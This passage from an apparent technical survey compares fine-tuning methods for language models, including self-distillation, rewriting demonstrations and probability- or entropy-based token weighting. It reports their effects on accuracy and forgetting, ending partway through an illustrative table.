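This procedure favours problems the model can already solve. If a single attempt succeeds with probability c, five attempts yield 5c correct answers on average. A problem with c = 0.9 therefore contributes an average of 4.5 answers, and one with c = 0.05 contributes 0.25. The harder problem contributes nothing 77% of the time, since 0.95⁵ is about 0.77. More samples help with such problems, but a problem the model never solves contributes nothing however many samples are drawn.

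Training a model on its own answers makes it more reliable at giving answers it already gives sometimes. This can help a lot in mathematics or coding, but it cannot teach the model the warranty period of a new heat pump unless the model happens to guess it.

### How recent the samples must be

A model trained on its own correct answers can still forget a great deal if it generated them all before training began. Chen and colleagues trained small models on one task for two epochs (passes through the data) and measured how much accuracy fell on average on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. They compared training on the models' own correct answers, training on correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, and RL, in which the model samples new answers at every step. The table gives the fall in percentage points.

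| Starting model | Trained on | Own answers, sampled once | Larger model's answers | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | instruction following | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| | general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| | arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 | 24.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | instruction following | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| | general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
| | arithmetic puzzles | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

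In three of the six comparisons, training on the model's own answers did more damage than training on the larger model's, although the model's own answers presumably contained few tokens that the starting model found unlikely. The KL divergence from the starting model doesn't explain this. Llama diverged less when it trained on its own answers about general knowledge than on the larger model's (39.3 against 48.4), but it forgot more. Across all the runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence was a weaker predictor here than in *RL's Razor*.

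These small models were trained at a learning rate of 0.0001. At a tenth of that rate, training on their own answers caused less forgetting, but the models did not reach the same accuracy on the target task, even with more epochs.

Two Qwen models trained on new answers sampled at the start of every epoch showed little or no forgetting, and they matched or beat ordinary SFT on instruction following and general knowledge. Training on answers saved from an RL run also worked almost as well as RL itself. The answers therefore don't have to come from the exact current model, but they do have to be updated roughly as it changes.

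It is less certain that the benefit comes from being on-policy. Both procedures train on answers from the starting model during the first epoch. If the other settings are the same, they differ only from the second epoch, when one repeats the old answers and the other uses new ones. Some of the benefit may come from not repeating answers, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of being on-policy.

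Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy data to the direction of the KL divergence. SFT minimises the divergence of the target distribution from the model, and RL minimises the divergence of the model from the target. The difference is that SFT uses samples from the target distribution, while RL uses samples from the model itself (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

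They illustrate this with a simulation in which one bell curve represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. When the simulated model was a single curve, its overlap with the old knowledge fell slightly less with SFT's divergence (by 0.64) than with RL's (by 0.70). When the model had two curves, which is probably closer to a language model with many abilities, the overlap fell by 0.12 with SFT's divergence, while RL's moved one curve to the new task and left the other almost unchanged. But RL's divergence also caused forgetting when the new task was further from the model's starting point, so on-policy training may protect least against forgetting when the task is most unfamiliar.

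### On-policy self-distillation

RL needs a reward, but many datasets contain only demonstrations. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) turns the demonstrations into a training signal for answers the model samples itself. Its method, SDFT, has the same name as Yang and colleagues' rewriting method.

The method uses one model in two roles. The student gets only the question x. The teacher gets the question, a demonstration c and a request to answer with a response of its own. The student samples an answer y, and both compute a next-token distribution at every position in it. Training then moves the student's distributions towards the teacher's. In theory, the quantity to minimise is

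KL(student ‖ teacher) = the average of log [π(y | x) / π(y | x, c)] over answers y from the student,

where π(y | x) is the probability of the answer given the question. This is equivalent to RL with a reward of log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x), so an answer earns a high reward if the demonstration makes it much more likely.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the opposite direction, KL(teacher ‖ student), worked best at each token. With this loss, the pull on a token's logit is q − p, where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the student's. In SFT, q is 1 for the demonstrated token, so the pull is 1 − p.

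Suppose the teacher in the heat pump example gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and "Righto" only 0.05, because it usually opens answers differently. The pull on "7" is then 0.85, almost as strong as in SFT, and the pull on "Righto" drops from 0.99 to 0.04. To learn "7", the student only has to reach a point in its answer where the number of years comes next, whereas when answering afresh it would have to guess "7" itself. But if it then writes "5", the teacher has to predict the rest of an answer that contradicts the demonstration.

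The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave worse results because it didn't benefit from what the student had learned, and using the current student as the teacher made training unstable.

The method works only if the demonstration makes the model a better teacher. On ToolAlpaca, a set of requests that require choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them as the teacher, with the demonstration in its prompt. The perfect score is unsurprising because the demonstration contains the correct call, but Shenfeld and colleagues also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found the reasoning valid in each. The teacher also stayed closer to the starting model than a model after SFT did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

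Self-distillation gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct higher accuracy than SFT on tool use, chemistry questions and medical questions, with little forgetting. When one model learned the three skills in sequence through self-distillation, it kept the earlier ones, whereas a model trained with SFT lost each skill once training moved on to the next. The gains held for pass@k up to k = 128, so self-distillation did more than increase the frequency of answers the model already tended to give.

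Sampling from the student was important. On tool use, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the model on fixed answers written by the teacher, which is close to rewriting. This worked better than ordinary SFT but worse than the full method.

Self-distillation can also preserve a style of reasoning that the training answers lack. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 31.2% on the medical questions before fine-tuning. SFT on the training answers, which contained no such reasoning, lowered the score to 23.5% and shortened the model's answers from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300. Self-distillation instead raised the score to 43.7% and kept the answers at about 4,200 tokens.

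The method took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long. It depends on how well the model learns from examples in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, the method scored lower than SFT with a 3B model, but 4 points higher with a 7B model and 7 points higher with a 14B model.

Shenfeld and colleagues report two further limits that matter for new behaviour. They found it difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning, because the method works poorly for large changes in how a model writes. Students also learned openings such as "Based on the text...", which make sense only for a teacher with a text in its prompt. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss fixed this without lowering accuracy, but it would also stop the model from learning a label that opens every answer, such as "WORKING".

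### New facts

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on facts the model could not have known. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025 and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. After SFT on these pairs, the model answered 80% of new questions with every detail correct, and 80% of indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year. With self-distillation, the figures were 89% and 98%. Training on the articles themselves gave only 9% and 7%.

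The comparison with SFT is uneven because the teacher had both the article and the answer in its prompt, while SFT used only the questions and answers. When the teacher had only the article, the score for fully correct answers fell from 89% to 75%. With only the answer, the score was lower still, so self-distillation taught fewer facts than SFT, which scored 80%, when both had the same information.

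Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, retested the method with a teacher that was given only the answer. They used four skill tasks (tool use and three sets of science questions) and news from after the models' training data ended. They also tested their own variant, Gold-Conditioned Distillation, in which the student generates no answers. The teacher's prompt contains the reference answer and an instruction to repeat it, and the student learns the teacher's distribution at each token of that answer. The skill scores in the table are averages over the four tasks.

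| Starting model | Tested on | Before | Ordinary SFT | On-policy self-distillation | Gold-Conditioned Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | skills | 46.6 | 68.9 | 63.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | skills | 53.9 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | skills | 48.0 | 70.5 | 41.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | skills | 58.5 | 71.2 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | news | 1.5 | 36.8 | 10.3 | 38.0 |
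| Qwen3-4B-Base | news | 1.0 | 35.5 | 7.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | news | 0.3 | 48.3 | 5.8 | 45.8 |

On-policy self-distillation taught the models very little of the news. It preserved their other abilities best, but a model that learns almost nothing would be expected to forget little. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the student's early answers about unfamiliar events are mostly wrong, and that the teacher's predictions along a wrong answer are a poor training signal.

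The results on skills are harder to reconcile with Shenfeld and colleagues' success, especially as Llama finished below its starting score. Some of these models are small, and Shenfeld and colleagues had found that small models make weak teachers. Shenfeld and colleagues also tuned the settings for each method, whereas Zhu and colleagues kept the learning rate and number of epochs the same. On-policy self-distillation might do better on skills with its own settings, but tuning would have to add at least 26 points to match SFT on the news.

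Gold-Conditioned Distillation follows the original answer, so it keeps the new fact and the new format. It would also teach the wrong sum, because the teacher is told to repeat the answer. Compared with SFT, it leaves more probability on alternative tokens. Zhu and colleagues looked at tokens in the tool-use data to which the teacher gave a probability of at most 0.85. SFT raised the average probability of these tokens from 0.10 to 0.94, while their method raised it only to 0.86 and left about twice as much probability as SFT on the alternatives that the starting model rated most likely. Spreading some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary gained at most 3 points on tool use, compared with 5.5 for their method, so it seems to matter which alternatives receive it. The effect on forgetting was small. After training on tool use, the average score on general tests was at most 0.8 points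 higher than with SFT.

### What regeneration loses

The next table shows the three procedures applied to the heat pump demonstration, assuming the developer checks final results against the reference's 82 months.

| Part of the demonstration | Rewriting | Answering afresh | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Righto" | replaced | replaced | barely learned |
| "WORKING" and "ANSWER" | kept if the rewrite copies the layout | lost | learned if the teacher copies the layout |
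| seven-year warranty | kept | the model guesses it about 1 time in 20 | learned if the student reaches the right point |
| 7 × 12 = 82 | restored if the model corrects it | correct sums fail the check | learned if the teacher repeats it |

Comparing only final results can also let through bad reasoning, because a model with the answer in its prompt can make a mistake halfway and still end on the right number. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a second model to judge the reasoning whenever the result is correct. On competition-style mathematics, only 53% of Llama-3.2-1B's rewrites and 69% of Mistral-7B's passed both checks. The original answers were kept where rewrites failed, so about a third to a half of the training data stayed as unlikely as before. These are probably the harder problems, where the original answers are least like the model's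 own.

Dropping the failures instead led to a smaller gain in mathematics when Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-3B, using a rewriter they had trained for the purpose. The model scored 18.9 on mathematics before fine-tuning and 20.3 after training on the 37,500 rewrites that passed. Adding the original answers to the other 12,500 problems raised the score to 21.1, and lowered the average on other tests only from 43.7 to 43.2. The quarter of the problems that the rewriter could not handle thus accounted for more than a third of the gain.

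Checks on the final answer also can't detect a change of method. An expert may solve a problem with a short argument that the model would never have found, and the rewrite may replace it with the model's usual routine. If the rewrite reaches the same answer, it still passes, but the model learns nothing from it about the better method. The model does keep habits that may be useful elsewhere, as with Olmo's long reasoning.

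Sometimes the rewrite instead follows the expert too closely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, found that this becomes more common as problems get harder. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write solutions to MATH problems with the reference in its prompt, then scored the solutions with the same model without the reference. The share of tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 was 9.1% for easy problems and 12.9% for hard ones. Both shares are well below the 22% to 24% of tokens that the same cut-off masked in the original MATH answers, although that range was measured with other models. Very unlikely passages increased more steeply, from 12% of text segments at the lowest difficulty level to 31% at the highest.

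Fine-tuning on rewritten solutions to easy problems improved the model, but fine-tuning on rewritten solutions to the hardest problems lowered its accuracy by 7%. In one example, the model had to count the vertical asymptotes of 2/(x² + x − 6). Without the reference solution, it solved for x step by step but got the wrong count. With the reference in its prompt, it began with one sentence of its own, then copied the reference almost word for word, so the solution was correct but barely rewritten.

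### Choosing tokens as the model writes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues fix this by using two predictions from the model to choose each token, one with the reference in the prompt and one without. From the six tokens most likely with the reference, they take the highest-ranked one that has a probability above 0.2 without it. If none qualifies, they take the top-ranked token anyway, so the solution can still include steps the model would never have found without the reference. At the end, they discard solutions with wrong results.

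The two copies gave the highest probability to the same token 92.5% of the time, so the rule changes only a small part of the text. But it reduced the share of tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 from 10.6% to 4.1%, and this share hardly rose as difficulty increased. After training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 41.6% on MATH, compared with 38.4% after plain rewriting and 36.0% before training. Plain rewriting lowered Qwen3-4B's coding score from 61.4% to 53.2%, while token selection raised it to 63.2%. The method needs two copies of the model in memory but takes little extra time.

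The rule suits reasoning better than facts. If a warranty has changed from five years to seven but the model still gives "5" a probability of 0.4, then "5" passes the test and "7" does not. The procedure therefore writes the old figure unless "5" is missing from the six proposals. A check on the result would then reject the answer, and the new fact would disappear from the data.

Hinted decoding, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, would probably keep the "7". It also mixes the predictions of a copy that has the answer (the imitator) and one that doesn't (the plain model), but the weights depend on the imitator's entropy H:

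log p = (1 − λ) log p(imitator) + λ log p(plain model), with λ = βH, limited to between 0 and 1.

The imitator's prediction determines the wording where it is confident, as it should be about the seven years, while the plain model's prediction determines it where the imitator is uncertain and many wordings are acceptable. A larger β makes the text more like the model's own but also leads to more wrong answers.

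The formula can produce faulty reasoning followed by a correct result, because the imitator has access to the result and its predictions become confident again at the end. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore use only the plain model once the reasoning is complete. Faulty reasoning then usually leads to a wrong result, which an ordinary check can catch.

Both details raised accuracy when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on mathematics. The model tried each problem once, and hinted decoding was used only for the problems it failed. After training, it scored 36.6% on competition problems, compared with 33.9% when the failed problems were dropped and 35.1% when the imitator alone rewrote them. The score with hinted decoding was 35.2% without the switch at the end, and at best 34.0% with a fixed λ in place of the entropy rule. Across the three models in the study, data generation and training together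 took four to thirteen times as many GPU hours as ordinary SFT.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues object that a copy of the model with the answer in its prompt is often too confident. It can have low entropy simply because it is repeating the answer, and hinted decoding then keeps the reference answer's style along with its logic. Their results only partly fit this objection. Token selection had a higher average than hinted decoding for all three models they tested, but the two methods were level on MATH for Llama.

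Zhang, Liu and colleagues combine hinted decoding with a loss that reduces the influence of any remaining unlikely tokens. For each token they compute φ = log p + H, where H is now the entropy of the model in training. For text the model samples itself, φ averages zero, because log p averages −H. A strongly negative φ means the token is much less likely than expected given the model's uncertainty. The loss on each token is −p^γ log p, with γ = exp(−φ).

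Suppose the model gives "7" a probability of 0.05 and spreads the rest over a few other numbers, for an entropy of about 1.5. Then φ is about −1.5 and γ is about 4.5, so the weight p^γ is less than two millionths. A fact that hinted decoding had preserved would then have almost no effect on training.

On regenerated data, the loss raised an untuned base model's score on competition problems from 25.5% to 27.4%. It slightly lowered the scores of two models that already had instruction or reasoning training, from 36.6% to 36.2% and from 44.6% to 43.8%. In a separate test on two models, Zhang, Liu and colleagues dropped every token with φ below a cut-off. The models averaged 55.0% and 59.1% with a cut-off of −5, but only 52.7% and 55.7% with a stricter cut-off of −1, so keeping the unlikely tokens between the two cut-offs evidently helped.

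### Learned rewriters and checks on meaning

According to Wang and colleagues, a fixed prompt has another weakness. The model writes the new answer in response to a request to rewrite something, but during fine-tuning it has to produce that answer from the question alone. An answer that is natural as a rewrite can be unlikely when the model is given only the question.

They therefore trained a rewriter with RL. It consists of the starting model plus a small set of trainable parameters, and writes ten versions of each answer. A version gets a reward only if its result is correct and a second model accepts its reasoning. The reward is larger if the starting model assigns the version a high probability given only the question, and if the version differs in meaning from the other accepted ones. The share of rewrites that passed the checks rose from 53% to 60% for the smallest model and from 69%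 to 77% for the largest.

The table compares average scores after fine-tuning. "Failures only" is Mind the Gap, an earlier method in which the model first tries every problem and rewrites the reference answer only for the problems it fails.

| Starting model | Tests | Before | Original answers | Fixed prompt | Failures only | Learned rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | mathematics | 12.4 | 15.4 | 13.8 | 12.9 | 15.1 |
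| | other | 27.3 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.4 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | mathematics | 18.9 | 21.8 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| | other | 45.2 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B | mathematics | 10.6 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.5 |
| | other | 40.5 | 32.8 | 35.4 | 34.4 | 37.6 |

Rewriting with a fixed prompt kept only a third to just over half of the improvement in mathematics from the original answers, and prevented only a quarter to two fifths of the forgetting. The learned rewriter kept at least three quarters of the improvement and prevented most of the forgetting. But training it required another 50,000 demonstrations, as many as the fine-tuning itself used. The other methods did not use this extra data.

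Much of the benefit came from the reward for likely text. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a rewriter only for passing the checks, it passed them most often, at 78%, but the 3B model then averaged 39.2 on the other tests, about 4 points less than with the full reward and slightly less than with a fixed prompt. An answer can be correct and, in some sense, in the model's own words, yet still not be one the model would give to the question.

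All these checks need a result that a program can compare, which answers about law or business often lack. For such answers, *RAFT* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) converts the original and the rewrite into vectors that represent their meaning, and keeps the original if the two are not similar enough. Another model then merges each accepted rewrite with its original, and several judge models choose the best of repeated attempts. Fine-tuning combines SFT on the merged answers with on-policy distillation from the starting model, which has the merged answer in its prompt.

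Across five domains and three models, in-domain accuracy was 23% higher in relative terms than with ordinary SFT. Scores on a test of open-ended questions and a test of instruction following were 18% and 10% higher, though still below those of the starting models. The method has so many components that it is hard to tell from these results how much the similarity check contributes. The check should catch a rewrite that goes off topic or leaves out half the answer. But a rewrite that changes a seven-year warranty to five years would probably pass, because it differs from the original by only one word.

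## Down-weighting unlikely tokens and examples

Down-weighting multiplies each token's loss by a weight, which can depend on the token's probability, the entropy of the model's prediction at that point, or the loss of the whole answer. A mask is the extreme case, in which every weight is 0 or 1.

### Weights based on token probability

Multiplying a token's loss by a weight w changes its pull from 1 − p to w(1 − p). Standard SFT gives every token a weight of 1. Wu and colleagues propose a weight of p in a method they call Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT). They rewrite SFT as RL with a reward of 1/p, and multiplying by p makes the reward 1 for every demonstrated token. The training code recomputes p at every step and treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. Since p times the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, DFT maximises the average probability of the demonstrated tokens, whereas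 SFT maximises their average log probability.

Li and colleagues study a family of losses that includes both:

(1 − p^a)/a.

As a approaches 0, this loss becomes the standard loss, −log p. At a = 1 it is 1 − p, which has the same gradient as DFT. Its gradient is the standard loss's gradient multiplied by p^a, so a larger a makes the weight fall faster as p falls. The pull, p^a(1 − p), is greatest at p = a/(a + 1), which gives p = 0 for the standard loss, 0.5 for DFT and 0.91 for a = 10.

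InfoSFT, the method of Sabbaghi and colleagues, uses the weight

p × [logit(0.93) − logit(p)],

or zero where this is negative. Here logit(p) means the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rather than the model's score for a token. The table gives the weights at six probabilities.

| p | SFT | a = 0.5 | DFT (a = 1) | a = 10 | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.009 |
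| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because changing the learning rate can offset any common factor. Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.001, the weight falls by a factor of 500 with DFT and about 136 with InfoSFT. InfoSFT is therefore also a down-weighting method, although Sabbaghi and colleagues criticise down-weighting for suppressing new behaviour. InfoSFT's weight peaks at p = 0.57. It differs more clearly from DFT at high probabilities, where it stops training on tokens with p above 0.93.

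### The derivation of InfoSFT

A demonstration is only one of many valid answers, so the target in this derivation is the expert's whole distribution. Suppose the expert would write the demonstrated token with probability r.

To limit how far the model can move, Sabbaghi and colleagues next look for the distribution that maximises a reward R for the demonstrated token minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The solution multiplies the odds of the demonstrated token by e^u, where u = R/β, and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged.

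They then choose the u that most reduces the divergence between the expert and the model. The change in this divergence is

log(p·e^u + 1 − p) − r·u,

and its derivative with respect to u is the token's new probability minus r. The best update therefore gives the token exactly the expert's probability, which requires u = logit(r) − logit(p).

Suppose the expert opens 30% of answers with a greeting that the model gives a 5% probability. Raising that probability to 30% reduces the model's divergence from the expert by 0.32. Many steps of SFT on a single answer with the greeting might instead raise it to 99%, which would increase the divergence by 2.29 from its starting value.

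In practice nobody knows r, so InfoSFT replaces it with an average. Sabbaghi and colleagues estimate this average from the model's own correct answers, whose tokens had a mean probability of 0.905 to 0.936 across six combinations of model and dataset. They chose 0.93, which was also close to the best of the several values they compared. This average measures the model's confidence in its own text, which is only a proxy for the expert's confidence.

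In RL, the model would produce the demonstrated token only with probability p, so a reward of u would have an average effect of p × u. InfoSFT uses this product as the token's training weight. The product is negative when p is above 0.93, and training would then make words such as "is" and "of" less likely, so Sabbaghi and colleagues set negative weights to zero.

### What the optimality proof assumes

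The proof that this rule is close to the best possible one requires every demonstrated token to have a probability below 0.93/e², or about 0.126. The average in the mathematics data is around 0.8, so most tokens there are outside this range, and the weight also peaks outside it. The rule also matches the ideal one only if the expert's probability is the same for every token. For the greeting above, InfoSFT uses 0.93 as the expert's probability instead of 0.3, so it keeps raising the greeting's probability long after the model has reached the expert's rate. The proof that InfoSFT beats DFT compares it with a DFT step of one fixed size, and a larger DFT step might do better.

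The proof also treats each context separately. In real training, all contexts share parameters, so training on one task can damage another. To address this gap, Sabbaghi and colleagues rely on the observation that models that diverge more also tend to forget more, but that link was fairly weak in the experiments by Chen and colleagues described in the previous section.

A further problem is that the optimisation does not justify giving very unlikely tokens a small weight. Its best update for a token at p = 0.001 is u = 9.5, which would raise p to 0.93 in a single step, compared with u = 2.6 for a token at p = 0.5. The weight becomes small only after multiplying by p, a step that comes from the comparison with RL.

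The limit on movement doesn't justify InfoSFT's small weights for unlikely tokens either, so the case for them depends on its experiments. Sabbaghi and colleagues describe their rule as optimal under any such limit, but the best u in their proof doesn't depend on β. With an explicit and very tight cap on the KL divergence, the best weights become proportional to (r − p)/(1 − p), after the same multiplication by p. With r = 0.93, this is 0.93 at p = 0.001 and 0.86 at p = 0.5, so unlikely tokens would keep almost their full weight.

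### Accuracy in mathematics and code

In the mathematics experiments from the first section, Wu and colleagues also trained each model with DFT. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% over five tests before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. The 7B version rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. DFT also beat SFT at each of the four learning rates they tried with the smaller model, so a poorly chosen rate for SFT does not explain the gap. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2% to 54.9%, while DFT raised it to 67.7%.

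Sabbaghi and colleagues repeated this set-up with InfoSFT added, using 100,000 mathematics solutions and, separately, 12,000 code-related answers. In the table, "one" is the accuracy of a single answer. For mathematics, the model generated that answer by always choosing the most likely next token.

| Model | Training | MATH500, one | MATH500, pass@8 | AMC, one | AMC, pass@8 | HumanEval, one | HumanEval, pass@8 |
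|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | none | 33.2 | 77.5 | 34.9 | 63.4 | 40.9 | 56.7 |
| | SFT | 61.6 | 81.1 | 31.3 | 54.4 | 43.0 | 58.8 |
| | DFT | 59.2 | 77.0 | 30.1 | 56.4 | 46.7 | 58.9 |
| | InfoSFT | 66.2 | 84.3 | 41.0 | 67.5 | 46.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen-Math-7B | none | 52.8 | 82.9 | 39.8 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| | SFT | 53.4 | 84.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| | DFT | 65.4 | 83.2 | 34.1 | 58.9 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
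| | InfoSFT | 69.7 | 87.2 | 43.4 | 69.1 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 3.2 | 20.5 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 38.4 | 66.0 |
| | SFT | 24.0 | 57.4 | 8.4 | 31.7 | 40.9 | 66.3 |
| | DFT | 15.5 | 29.6 | 6.0 | 15.2 | 41.8 | 54.4 |
| | InfoSFT | 27.8 | 58.8 | 13.2 | 35.2 | 44.8 | 64.6 |

InfoSFT had the highest score in every mathematics column for all three models. AMC has only 83 problems, so the smaller Qwen model's rise from 34.9% to 41.0% is about five more problems solved. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, because each number is based on three training runs and the result was consistent across models. In coding, InfoSFT and DFT scored about the same on the Qwen models. SFT fitted the training answers more closely than InfoSFT did, so its lower test scores do not come from learning the demonstrations less well. SFT did better than InfoSFT when the training answers were long reasoning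 traces in an unfamiliar format.

### Why DFT narrows the range of answers

The two studies have conflicting results for DFT. Wu and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.4% on MATH500 after DFT and 16.9% after SFT, while Sabbaghi and colleagues found 15.5% after DFT and 24.0% after SFT. The studies used different learning rates and generated answers differently. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, drawing each token from the model's own distribution. At a temperature of 0, used in the "one" columns for mathematics above, the model always takes its most likely token.

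This matters because a model that spreads its probability widely will sometimes sample a poor token and go wrong partway through a long solution. DFT makes models more certain, which reduces such errors but doesn't necessarily improve the answers they give at temperature 0. For Qwen-Math-1.5B on MATH500, DFT led by 21 points at temperature 1 but trailed by 2.4 points at temperature 0. Greater certainty can't be the whole explanation, since the 7B model's answers at temperature 0 were also much better after DFT than after SFT.

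A case with two valid continuations shows why the loss has this effect. Suppose 60% of the demonstrations continue with token A and 40% with token B, and let p be the model's probability for A. SFT settles at p = 0.6, the same proportions as in the data. DFT maximises

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is greatest at p = 1, so B disappears even though two in five experts would choose it. InfoSFT settles at p = 0.63. For any token below the 0.93 limit, its weight amounts to maximising 2.59p plus the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probability p, and the entropy term keeps both options in use.

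Sabbaghi and colleagues observed this pattern in training, where the entropy of the models' predictions fell to almost zero with DFT, stayed high with SFT and did not collapse with InfoSFT. On the two Qwen models, InfoSFT had the highest pass@k for every k from 1 to 64. The tradeoff with DFT is clearest in Llama's coding results, where the accuracy of single answers rose from 38.4% to 41.8% but pass@8 fell from 66.0% to 54.4%. A developer who needs one answer per question might accept that, but it is a drawback if the model will be trained further with RL, which can only reinforce good answers that the model still produces.

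DFT also beat ordinary SFT when Wu and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, which suggests that DFT's benefit does not depend on suppressing text from other sources. They sampled answers to the training problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at temperature 1 and kept about 140,000 correct ones. After training on these answers, the model averaged 24.0% on the five tests with ordinary SFT and 35.4% with DFT. The answers were on-policy when training began, so DFT's advantage here probably comes from concentrating probability on the tokens the model already preferred.

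### Forgetting with InfoSFT and DFT

To measure forgetting, Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions and on tool use. They trained with each method at several learning rates and for one or two epochs, which gave ten runs per method for chemistry and eight for tool use. They tested the model's earlier abilities with three tests, one each for coding, mathematics and instruction following. The table shows the average score across the three tests and all the runs.

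| Method | Chemistry | Earlier abilities | Tool use | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.4 | 73.8 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| DFT | 58.3 | 74.9 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| InfoSFT | 62.3 | 75.1 | 64.8 | 74.1 |

InfoSFT matched SFT on chemistry and scored 1.3 points higher on earlier abilities. DFT scored about the same as InfoSFT on earlier abilities but 4 points lower on chemistry. When the new task was tool use, SFT produced the most learning and the most forgetting. Its best run scored 69.2% on tool use and 67.2% on earlier abilities, compared with 68.0% and 70.7% for InfoSFT's best run.

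Scores differ less between methods than between learning rates. After two epochs of SFT on tool use, the model scored 75.1% on earlier abilities at the lowest learning rate and 67.2% at the highest. The tool-use scores are also noisy. They mostly move in steps of about one point, as they would on a test of roughly a hundred items, and InfoSFT's score fell from 65.0% to 60.8% in one-epoch runs when the learning rate was five times higher.

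### Weighting by entropy

Weights based only on p do not separate tokens on which the model is unsure from confident conflicts, where it strongly expects another token. Diao and colleagues blame forgetting mainly on the conflicts, so they want training to go on at nearly full strength where the model is unsure. Their method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), weights each token's loss by the entropy of the model's prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

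weight = (entropy over the 20 most likely tokens) / log 20.

Since log 20 is about 3, an entropy of 1.5 gives a weight of 0.5. Calculating entropy over only 20 tokens saves memory, and the result has a correlation of 0.999 with the full entropy.

The method came from an experiment in which Diao and colleagues masked all tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, removing them from the loss. This almost eliminated forgetting. In the main experiments they used the soft weight instead of the mask. The table gives the average score on the target tasks and then the average on three general tests.

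| Model | Trained on | Before | SFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | mathematics | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | mathematics | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | mathematics | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 39.4 / 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | medicine | 72.6 / 86.1 | 73.6 / 81.3 | 73.7 / 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | tool use | 60.5 / 81.1 | 61.4 / 74.8 | 60.8 / 77.5 |

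EAFT prevented between a third and almost four fifths of the forgetting caused by SFT. Its effect on learning is harder to judge, because SFT itself gained only about a point on the target task in the three 4B experiments. The best test is the 32B model, which gained 22.7 points with SFT and 21.7 with EAFT, so the entropy weight evidently preserved most of the useful training signal.

Diao and colleagues also tried masking the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, regardless of probability. The 4B model's mathematics score then dropped to 65.6, below its level before training. They conclude that confident conflicts carry information the model needs, and that a soft weight preserves it. But the mask also removed tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and losing those may have caused the drop. Several other formulas that reduce the weight at low entropy also protected general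 abilities, so the exact formula matters little.

The next table applies the three methods to the heat pump answer. It reuses the invented probabilities from before, and its entropies are invented to match the earlier descriptions of where the rest of the probability lies.

| Token | Kind | p | Entropy | DFT | InfoSFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Righto" | replaceable wording | 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
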